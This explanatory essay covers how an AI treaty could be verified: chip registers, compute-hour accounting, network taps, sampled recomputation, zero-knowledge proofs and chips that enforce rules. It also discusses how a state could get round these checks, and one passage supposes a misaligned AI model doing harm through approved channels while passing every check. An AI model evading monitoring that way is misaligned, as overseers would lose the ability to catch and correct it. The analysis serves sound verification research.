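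Customs officers might notice a country importing more chips than its declared data centres could use, and banks could flag large payments for AI hardware. But shell companies can disguise the payments, and customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. This is a serious limitation in China's case, because it has a domestic chip industry and a long border.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, but estimates that its dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Most of the rest is probably unpublicised rather than deliberately concealed, but an outsider can't easily tell which is which. Intelligence agencies can do better, and the American think tank IFP recommends that they develop ways to monitor compute without foreign cooperation. But other governments may be unable to check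 their findings, as with the accusation over Lop Nur. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence and give more weight to evidence from people.

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, chip technicians and AI researchers, and any of them might report it. If 500 people knew about it and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be over 99%. But their decisions would not be independent, because a government would choose loyal people, watch them and tell most of them very little. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider the effect of whistleblower programmes uncertain, though they think the programmes are nearly ready to use.

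Existing whistleblower programmes operate where reporting is much safer. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An engineer who reports a secret state programme may instead face prison. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, since a government could block a hotline. That helps with staff at declared laboratories, and it might reveal that several of their best researchers have stopped coming to work.

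For now, a treaty would have to depend heavily on these older methods. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An idle data centre is fairly easy to check because it draws little power and gives off little heat. When a data centre is running, its heat and power use show only that the chips are busy, so inspectors need another way to find out whether the owner has reported all the work.

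### Accounting for every chip-hour

The basic method is again bookkeeping. Over any period,

*unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − logged work − idle time*.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for in a fortnight. If its logs show 30 million hours of work and 2.6 million idle, one million are unexplained. That equals about 3,000 chips running full-time for the fortnight, which could perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, far below a threshold of 10^26. The verifier only has to explain enough hours that the remainder could not add up to a violation.

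In November 2026 two proposals from the AI Futures Project applied this idea to AI companies. One, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), suggested that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm how the compute they can see is divided and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks, including plans whose rules never mention compute. For example, a company that promises to wait before using a new model internally could break that promise by running the model on chips the auditors don't know about.

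*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the accounts would work. Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job, listing the type of chip, the chip-hours used, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also point to the code and data. Entries for inference would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output feeds back into training. The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit and estimate how much of its hardware stood idle because it was spare, broken or not yet in service.

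AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that does, plus 2% on customer traffic that it later trains on. A company that had agreed to slow down might cut that total to 20% and use 51% to serve customers. Every two weeks, it would publish the breakdown, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless. Dean and Larsen want these reports to carry legal liability as soon as possible, partly because executives who could be punished for a false report will investigate their own staff.

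Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would withstand a company that wanted to cheat. They worry most about work on outside compute that never appears in the company's books, and about capability research labeled as something harmless. With more robust auditing, they argue, the error could fall to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is a design estimate. If it means 6% of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 48 days, and a company with a 20% limit on capability research might really be at 26%.

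A treaty would also face a problem that a company audit largely avoids. National law can punish an executive for lying to an auditor, but a government that has decided to cheat may order the company to lie. Foreign verifiers would want some evidence that neither the company nor its government had produced. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors vetted by the verifier, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing took place and comparing the total with the logs. They list how to estimate computing from power use as an open research problem.

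### How much could stay hidden

According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), Plan A would put 98.5% of AI chips in audited data centres called whitesites and leave the other 1.5% untracked. The estimate of the untracked share is quite uncertain, and the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval is 0.1%. These figures assume that both governments want the count to succeed, that the supply chain stays narrow, and that phones and home computers remain poor substitutes for AI chips for about ten years.

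Monitoring would be cheap relative to the size of the industry. Alexander guesses in Astral Codex Ten that, on top of the cost of the equipment, regulation might raise chip prices by a few percent. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year, which would offset that increase within a couple of months. Limited access and the chips that went missing before counting began are therefore bigger obstacles to better coverage than money.

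Even percentages this small can represent a lot of computing power. If 1.5% of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents went untracked, those 300,000 could perform about 10^27 operations in 100 days, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each. Epoch AI equates its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. The table uses the 22 million figure.

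| Untracked share | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 132 days |
| 1.5% | 330,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 9 days |
| 3% | 660,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4 days |

So even at the optimistic end, a cheat could pass 10^26 operations in under five months. The stock is also growing quickly, and by 2029, when the AI Futures Project imagines its deal, 1.5% of it will be many more chips. No realistic register could rule out every run above a fixed threshold of this size, let alone the smaller runs that may suffice as algorithms improve.

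The table assumes the worst case in one respect, that one project controls all the untracked chips and can use them together. Many would be in different countries and have unrelated owners. Some would be broken, old, or in batches too small to be worth connecting. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run on scattered chips was only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. A single site with 330,000 H100s would avoid that problem, but it would need around 460 megawatts and be much easier to find.

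Good coverage can limit how large a secret project could be relative to everyone else. Plan A estimates that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading AI companies had before the deal, even if the cheating government had prepared its diversion skilfully. How much protection this gives depends on what the declared chips are doing. Under Plan A they continue with approved research, so the secret project starts well behind. If an agreement shut down all the declared data centres, the same secret project could be the most powerful AI project in the world.

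Plan A puts the chance that a covert project would develop AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%. That estimate depends on monitoring the legal AI systems, because a secret laboratory that could use them freely as researchers would need far fewer chips of its own. As Friedman points out, Plan A also gives a roughly 48% chance, several times higher, that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

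## Can inspectors check what chips compute without reading the data?

An account of chip-hours relies on the owner's description of each job. An inspector could test that description by reading the code, data and model, but these are what a rival government would most like to steal. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an inspector check the description while the owner keeps all three secret.

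Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, published an influential early scheme in 2023. An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run each one came from. To check the answer, they would rerun a short stretch of the training from one saved copy of the weights and see whether it produced the next copy. If a developer had hidden a large run, some fingerprints would match nothing in the transcript.

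The scheme depends on chips taking these snapshots accurately, and a government that suspects its rival of tampering with chips has little reason to trust them. New chips also take years to design and install. Much recent work therefore focuses on collecting evidence from the cables, which inspectors can reach without changing the chips.

### From the cable to the sealed room

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out a detailed design of this kind. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and published the design as a working draft, hoping specialists would point out its mistakes. The design should fit existing data centres and use mostly parts that are already on sale.

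The owner first groups the chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred. Each pod exchanges data with the outside world only through monitored cables, so every prompt and answer passes through one. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic using a glass splitter, which sends part of the light down a second fibre. A simple circuit in the tap then turns each batch of traffic into a commitment.

A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the data, or find other data that produces the same string. The tap signs each commitment with a secret key to show where it came from. Nobody can reprogram the circuit, and it treats a chat, a login and a file transfer the same way.

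Both sides store the commitments, but only the prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly. The prover also writes a manifest of what each batch contained. For example, it might record that commitments 5,001 to 5,040 cover the answer to one prompt. The confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted.

Later, the verifier picks some commitments at random and sends the list over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. The prover has to supply the matching data. At least three separately built computers then do the same work: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each computer recalculates the commitments to confirm that the prover brought the right data. It then runs the declared model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. Finally, it applies the rules of the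 agreement, for instance by checking that the model is on an approved list. (Some rules, such as a ban on certain uses, require judgement, and Cankaya would give that work to AI inspectors.)

A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree on it. If they find nothing wrong, both sides receive a list of the commitments that passed. If they find a problem, both sides learn which commitments look suspicious. If the computers disagree, the two sides investigate. A prover who can't produce the data behind a commitment has failed outright. A recomputed answer that doesn't match is harder to interpret, because a fault or an error in the records could also explain it.

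Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls this approach structured transparency. The parties agree on a few claims that outsiders can check, and keep the weights, training data and customer data private. The approach is also an attempt at the filterability Daley asked for, since the prover can see every message that leaves the site.

The taps are broad, because they fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a pod. Cankaya counts it as an advantage that new software could search old records for new kinds of violation. The system is kept narrow by limits on which programs may run in the sealed room. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer can check that both sides have signed a program before it runs, which gives the prover a veto. Without that veto, a verifier could use the stored records to check almost anything.

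### What each side must still trust

Neither government has to trust a processor made by the other, and Cankaya thinks one that both could trust is close to unattainable. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This adds no components and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

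Each side watches what the other's devices send. The prover gets a copy of every message the verifier's tap sends and recalculates the commitments to check that the message contains nothing else. The tap could still hide information in the timing of its signals or in slight variations of the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts each signal from light to electricity and back, then sends it on at a random moment. That equipment could alter the commitments, so another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device for comparison.

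Each side must still trust its own computers. Both must also trust a few parts that cannot compute, such as the glass splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The verifier must also believe that it knows about every large data centre. When a commenter pointed out that secret data centres would defeat the scheme, Cankaya agreed and described chip tracking as an important problem outside the design's scope.

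The site needs physical guarding because commitments cover only the traffic that passes through a tap. Cryptography can't reveal that a technician has run a second cable into the pod. Cameras and tamper-evident seals help, but Cankaya doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future. Guards or sensors must therefore record who enters and which machines they touch, and inspectors must examine randomly chosen parts. Sensors must also detect radio or sound signals that could carry data past the tap, and filters must block signals on the power lines.

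The servers' hidden signals don't have to be eliminated entirely, and Cankaya considers it much easier to hold them below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a cheat could move about 11 megabytes a day, which is very little for a large computation. The sealed room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets there and a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest computer could leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, since a missing verdict is also a signal. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, so the prover could guard it heavily.

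These checks work only while the host state lets the equipment and its guards stay. A government could unplug a network tap as easily as Iran removed the IAEA's cameras.

### Why a small sample can be enough

Recomputing everything would require a second data centre as large as the first. Random sampling avoids this. Suppose each record has a probability *p* of being chosen for a check, and cheating affects *k* records. One false record escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore

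*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*.

If inspectors check one record in a thousand and a violation involves 5,000 records, they have about a 99.3% chance of catching it. If it involves only 500, the chance falls to 39%.

The formula assumes that the verifier chooses each record independently, that the prover can't predict the choice, and that a check always exposes a false record. If checks expose a false record only half the time, the 99.3% drops to about 92%. The probability of detection can fall much further if the choices aren't independent. If the verifier picks whole blocks of 1,000 consecutive records, still covering one record in a thousand, the prover could pack all 5,000 false records into five blocks. The verifier would then have only five chances to find one, and the probability of detection would be about 0.5%. So the two sides would need to negotiate carefully over how the tap divides traffic into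 batches, a question that Cankaya's draft leaves open.

Inspectors can also check a fixed number of records instead of a fixed fraction. As with the chip register, if 3,000 checks find no false records, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. This keeps the work small. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical requests to a large model every day would occupy about three ordinary server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the exact behaviour of AI chips.

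Even 0.1% can be a large number of answers, though. Cankaya's system overview uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 checks all passed, the 95% limit would still allow up to about 17 million false answers a day. That is about 200 chips' worth of work, which is too little to matter for training a frontier model but plenty for someone who wanted an AI system's help with a forbidden weapons project. The number of checks needed therefore depends on what the agreement forbids.

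Sampling works best against a state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while secretly breaking it, because that state has to avoid detection every time. Cryptographers call such a state a covert adversary. Even if monitors had only a 1% chance of noticing a violation on any given day, independently of other days, they would have a 97% chance of noticing one that lasted a year. An openly hostile state, by contrast, can attack the system repeatedly until something works, or throw the inspectors out. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, sampling raises the rate of detection while leaking very little extra secret information.

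A covert adversary still has advantages. It can build a copy of the monitoring system at home and practise until an attack works reliably. It can also blame an alarm on faulty equipment, which will sound plausible if honest sites often set off false alarms. Deterrence also assumes the cheat is a government that fears the consequences. One reader of Cankaya's draft noted that a misaligned AI model, one with aims its developers did not intend, might not care about getting caught later. It could do harm through approved channels while every commitment still matched.

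### When two chips give different answers

Recomputation is easiest to judge if the same input always gives exactly the same output. AI chips often seem to give different outputs for the same input because they add thousands of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, with rounding to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

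Different types of chip and versions of software add numbers in different orders. The order can even depend on how many users' requests a chip is handling at once. If an auditor accepts small mismatches, a cheat could hide messages or extra work inside them.

Cankaya found that nearly all of this apparent randomness disappears if the prover records the type of chip, the exact model, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. When these were held fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit. The exceptions came from a few routines in which parallel calculations update the same total in no fixed order, and developers can usually choose alternatives.

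Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In a test on one part of a small language model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the real chip. A verifier might therefore not need the same hardware to check the work. Rounding errors are also useful evidence, because a different chip or a secretly modified program would usually produce a different pattern.

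These tests are encouraging, but the imitated model had only 4 billion parameters, and every chip came from Nvidia. An agreement with China would also need the method to work on Huawei's chips. A critic commenting on the system overview argued that every piece of software involved must reproduce its results exactly, that suppliers keep some of this software secret, and that any update could break the reproduction. Cankaya replied that the most common inference programs already reproduce results exactly. The critic conceded the point for inference but not for training.

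### The case for starting with inference

An inspector can recompute a chatbot's answer in isolation because it depends on a fixed model and a prompt, whereas a training step depends on all the steps before it. To rerun a step from the middle of training, the inspector needs the model's weights at that point and the training program's other working data. Together these can exceed ten terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Training also uses more routines whose results vary from run to run, although some leading developers already avoid such routines because they make training less stable.

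*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested recomputation on different devices and found that errors in the weights stayed within tolerance but grew as the recomputed stretch of training got longer. A developer can keep each stretch short by making commitments more often, but every commitment slows the training run.

The cables that carry training traffic would also be hard to monitor. Chips in training constantly exchange huge updates, while inference mostly moves text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a speed of around 400 gigabytes per second for the fast connections between server racks, and estimates from Google's figures that serving text requires only about 20 kilobytes per second for each rack. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01%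 as much as the centre. Taps on the internal cables used for training would be harder to install and would probably have to sample the traffic.

For these reasons, Cankaya would verify inference first and rely on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This approach suits an agreement to pause training, because if inspectors can establish that a data centre spends nearly all its time answering requests with approved models, they know it has little capacity left to train new ones.

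*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Making those attempts is itself inference, so limiting the data that servers exchange might hardly slow this kind of training. The post concludes that inspectors would need to meet at least one of these conditions:

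- They account for more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory.
- They wipe the servers' memory every few minutes.
- They recompute outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

The prototypes the post considers leave room for hidden data in about 1% of the traffic, which is a hundred times too much. A later addition to the post is more hopeful, describing memory accounting and precise recomputation as "probably workable". By the post's estimate, developers would need at least a year to get around any of these measures, if they could at all, though AI systems that do research quickly might shorten that.

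The sceptics are right that inspectors need to do more than label a job "inference". But their third condition also makes Cankaya's work on rounding more valuable, because outputs that match to the last bit leave very little room for hidden data. Starting with inference seems sensible for a pause, if the checks meet one of the thresholds. It would not be enough for Plan A, which allows approved research to continue, so inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

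### The first pilots

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its software uses a method called DiFR, which checks whether an answer came from the declared model while allowing for small numerical differences. This means the pilot can run without Cankaya's exact matching, but a cheat could exploit some of the tolerance.

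Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification equipment on H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. The team's independence matters because Lucid has an interest in finding that its own product works. Amodo Design's account of the two projects describes their set-ups but gives no detection rates.

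Amodo has published measurements for one supporting technique, the memory wipe, which is meant to erase anything a cheat might have stored on a server, such as the weights of a secret model. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey explains that the prover fills the memory with numbers calculated from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A server that answers correctly must have been storing the numbers, which leaves no space for anything else.

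From tests on H200 equipment, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and around 24 hours with them. The disks slow down badly when filled completely. Even 43 minutes is much longer than the few-minute interval that the sceptical post calls for. Engineers could move the disks out of the monitored servers, but wiping the remaining memory would still take too long with the current method.

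These pilots are small compared with a data centre of 100,000 chips, let alone a treaty that covers millions. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make network taps and similar devices work, but they expect cheats to be able to get round them until research and testing have progressed substantially.

### Proofs that need no sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours always knows, while a bluffer has to guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend has good reason to believe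 that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

A developer could use more elaborate mathematics to prove that a committed model, given a committed prompt, produced the recorded answer, without showing the verifier the prompt or the weights. The verifier's computers would then no longer handle the prover's secrets, so the two sides could do without the sealed room, the part of the design that a prover has most reason to fear.

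The main obstacle is computing time. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to generate a proof for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, with an input of 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). The chip could do the original calculation in about half a second, so the proof takes well over a thousand times as long.

Sampling helps here too. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce around 11,000 such proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the day's requests were false. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, but this assumes that proving time keeps growing at the modest rate seen in smaller models. The calculation also uses fairly short requests, while real ones average about 6,000 tokens, according to a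 usage study that Cankaya cites elsewhere.

The technique is also less mature than recomputation. Current systems work with whole numbers and don't reproduce a chip's rounding, so the proved answer can differ slightly from the recorded one. Most require the developer to publish the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers), which many companies keep secret. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B".

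Even if proofs took less computation, the parties would still need taps, guards and an account of every chip-hour. A proof covers only the calculation it describes and can't rule out that the same chips did something else an hour later.

### If someone breaks the signatures

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies also said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards cover newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

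The companies did not discuss treaty monitoring, but it depends on some of the same tools. A prover that could forge a tap's signature could replace the real commitments with false ones calculated from an innocent set of records, and the computers in the sealed room would then detect no problem. The commitments themselves are probably safe, since they use hash functions and one of the unaffected NIST standards builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, but outsiders can't be certain without the names of the algorithms.

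Cankaya's design has some protection against forged signatures because signing keys are only one of its several defences. The commitments travel over a guarded fibre, so a forger would also have to tamper with the link. A scheme that relied on signed reports from distant, unmonitored hardware would be much more vulnerable to forgery.

However, replacing a weak algorithm could be slow. Cankaya wants the taps to have fixed circuits so that there is no software for an attacker to hack, but engineers might then have to rebuild or replace the taps at every site, with both governments checking the work. Even without needing a rival's permission, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards.

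A newer algorithm may also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. This affected no production system, but a treaty might have adopted such a scheme and kept it for decades. Taps could sign every commitment with two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

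A treaty partner might worry even more about who learned of the weaknesses first. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. If the United States and China had already been using the affected algorithms to monitor each other, the United States would have known before China that the signatures were weak.

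## Should chips enforce the rules themselves?

Network taps and sealed rooms can expose a violation, but they can't stop one. A government that no longer minds getting caught can unplug the taps and keep training. Some researchers would therefore build some of the enforcement into the AI chips, so a state that breaks the rules can no longer use its own hardware.

The proposals differ in how much control they give. At the mild end, a chip helps a verifier observe by reporting a fact such as its location, and governments decide what to do about it. At the strong end, a chip stops working when its owner breaks a rule or when a rival government withholds a code. This adds a power to compel, which narrow verification was meant to leave out.

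### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server times the exchange. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, and the chip is no more than 100 km away. This places the chip within a circle around the server. If several servers in different places do the same, the chip must be where their circles overlap.

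An owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer, because nobody can make the signal travel faster. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not pass as a local one.

Cables bend and network equipment adds delays, which limits the method to the 20-mile accuracy that Voltgrid News reported. A circle of that radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, enough to include parts of both Singapore and Malaysia. The method could reveal that chips had left the country, but not that someone had moved them to a basement across the city. It also can't show who is using a chip, and many customers rent chips remotely.

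The private key is the method's weak point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. An ordinary computer in the approved building could then sign the replies while the chip worked somewhere else. But the method requires no site visit, and it leaks little information because it reveals only a rough location.

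Companies have begun to use such checks for export controls. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the American export-control agency. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

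Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to a company that declined. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips.

Here an American company gathers evidence for an American regulator. A treaty would need servers that both sides trust, and China's own chips would have to respond to them too.

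### Checking which software is running

Attestation is a processor's signed statement about the software it has loaded. It usually relies on a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When a program loads, the enclave computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key stored in the chip. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.

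This could help with safety tests. A developer may not want foreign testers to copy its model, and the testers may suspect that the developer has given them a less dangerous model than the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that both sides approve the testing program and run it in an enclave that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The testers could then check that the tested model's fingerprint matches that of the model in service.

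Nvidia already sells chips with such enclaves, but they may not withstand a well-resourced state with physical access to the chip. The manufacturer also normally certifies that a key belongs to a genuine chip, so under government pressure it could falsely certify a key. China would have to trust an American company's certification of American chips, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei.

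An enclave can also refuse to load any program that is not on an approved list. Switching it from reporting to enforcing may require only a new setting, so a state that accepts attestation has to consider who could change that setting later.

### A second processor to guard the first

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts both functions in a purpose-built device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival states could use one. The device contains a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and applies the agreed rules. It might save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can exchange data with. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip, and disables the device if someone tries to open or alter it.

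Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations. In a cluster of 30,000 chips, each guarantee processor could count its chip's operations and sign the total. If no total exceeds 3.3 × 10^21, the cluster has stayed within the limit, and the rival learns only the totals. The processors must also control the connections between chips. Otherwise the owner could split one large run across several clusters that each stay below the limit.

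With different software, the same processors could stop the run when the count reached the limit. Aarne and Petrie describe flexHEGs as a way to make verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. The claims about the future are unusual, because an inspector can only establish what a state has already done. A device that its owner cannot override could give a rival some assurance about what the state will do later, which might matter a great deal to a government that fears a sudden breakout.

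Any fixed rule would go out of date as algorithms improved, so the design allows updates. New rules would take effect once a designated group of approvers agreed to them. Each update would expire, so an owner could not keep the old rules indefinitely by refusing new ones. If the approvers disagreed, they could extend the existing rules, or the chips could fall back on a permanent baseline that would also serve as a bill of rights. The drawback for the states that sign is that the approvers would be legislating for every chip that runs these rules.

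*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and attach it to existing chips. That would shorten the wait for new hardware, although a device added later needs at least as much protection against tampering as a built-in one. States would still need a register of chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered compute to remain available, and they rely on intelligence agencies to look for larger stockpiles.

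### The H20 and the fear of hidden functions

No state can be certain that a chip designed by its rival does only what the rival describes. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for advanced chips to carry tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, said that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them.

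China published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia had no simple way to prove there was none. An agreement based on flexHEGs would make such proof harder, because the chips would openly contain the kind of control that China suspected Nvidia of hiding. Each government would have to believe that the control enforced only the agreed rules.

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to build that confidence. States could adapt an existing open-source security chip and have experts from every side review it. But reviewers may miss a weakness that the designer planted. Some people suspect the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Designing a chip together from scratch would be safer, because each side would have to justify every choice to the others. The enclosure probably needs joint design most, since engineers know less about proving that physical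 defences are sound than about checking software.

If the two sides can't work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification and install both in every device. The device would lock unless both processors gave the same output, so neither side could secretly let a forbidden run through. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one fitted inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the added cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip.

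But the duplicate processors don't stop one side from disabling the other's chips. If a mismatch locks the device, either side can trigger the lock by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The United States could no longer use a backdoor to approve a forbidden American run, but it could still use one to shut down a Chinese data centre. Aarne and Petrie reject a related arrangement, in which each bloc would make the guarantee processors for the other's chips, because the maker could restrict its rival's chips by building a flaw into the licensing mechanism.

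A device that only reports would be less dangerous here. If its two processors disagreed, the parties would have an alarm to investigate while the chip kept working. This seems a good reason to use the hardware only for reporting at first, and to leave enforcement out until the rivals have much more experience with each other's designs.

The factory needs watching as well. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, representatives of each bloc would be present during production, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would pick perhaps one finished device in a thousand for much closer examination, including detailed images of its circuits. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With a single altered device, the chance would be 0.1%.

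How serious that is depends on what the cheat wants to do. A secret training run needs thousands of compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to steal a powerful model from a protected system. Distributing devices at random would help, because a buyer could not count on receiving the altered one. But an inspector who picks the right device may still not recognise sabotage in the silicon.

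### Permission that runs out

A remote shutdown command works only if it reaches the chip, so an owner who expects one can avoid it by disconnecting the network. With an expiring licence, the chip holds a signed permission to operate for a certain period or number of operations, and it stops when the permission runs out unless it receives a new one. Disconnecting the network blocks renewal, so the chip stops sooner.

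A long licence gives a government time to cheat. With 300,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations takes under ten days, so a government that started cheating on the first day of a 30-day licence could finish three such runs before the chips stopped. A one-day licence would leave much less time, but a broken link or a diplomatic quarrel could then halt a hospital's AI service within a day.

Licences also depend on digital signatures. A government that forged them or stole the signing key could keep its chips running after its rival withheld permission. A government might also secretly remove the licence check from its own chips, and the rival would find out only when the licences expired and the chips kept working.

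### How each side could stop the other

Mutually assured compute destruction relies on both licences and geography. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier idea from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They argued that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, rivals would sabotage its projects before it succeeded. Those rivals would have to find their own way to do this, whereas AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would have states deliberately make themselves vulnerable as part of a deal.

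Kokotajlo explained how chips could enforce the rules themselves in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. If either government stopped sending codes, the other country's new chips would stop working.

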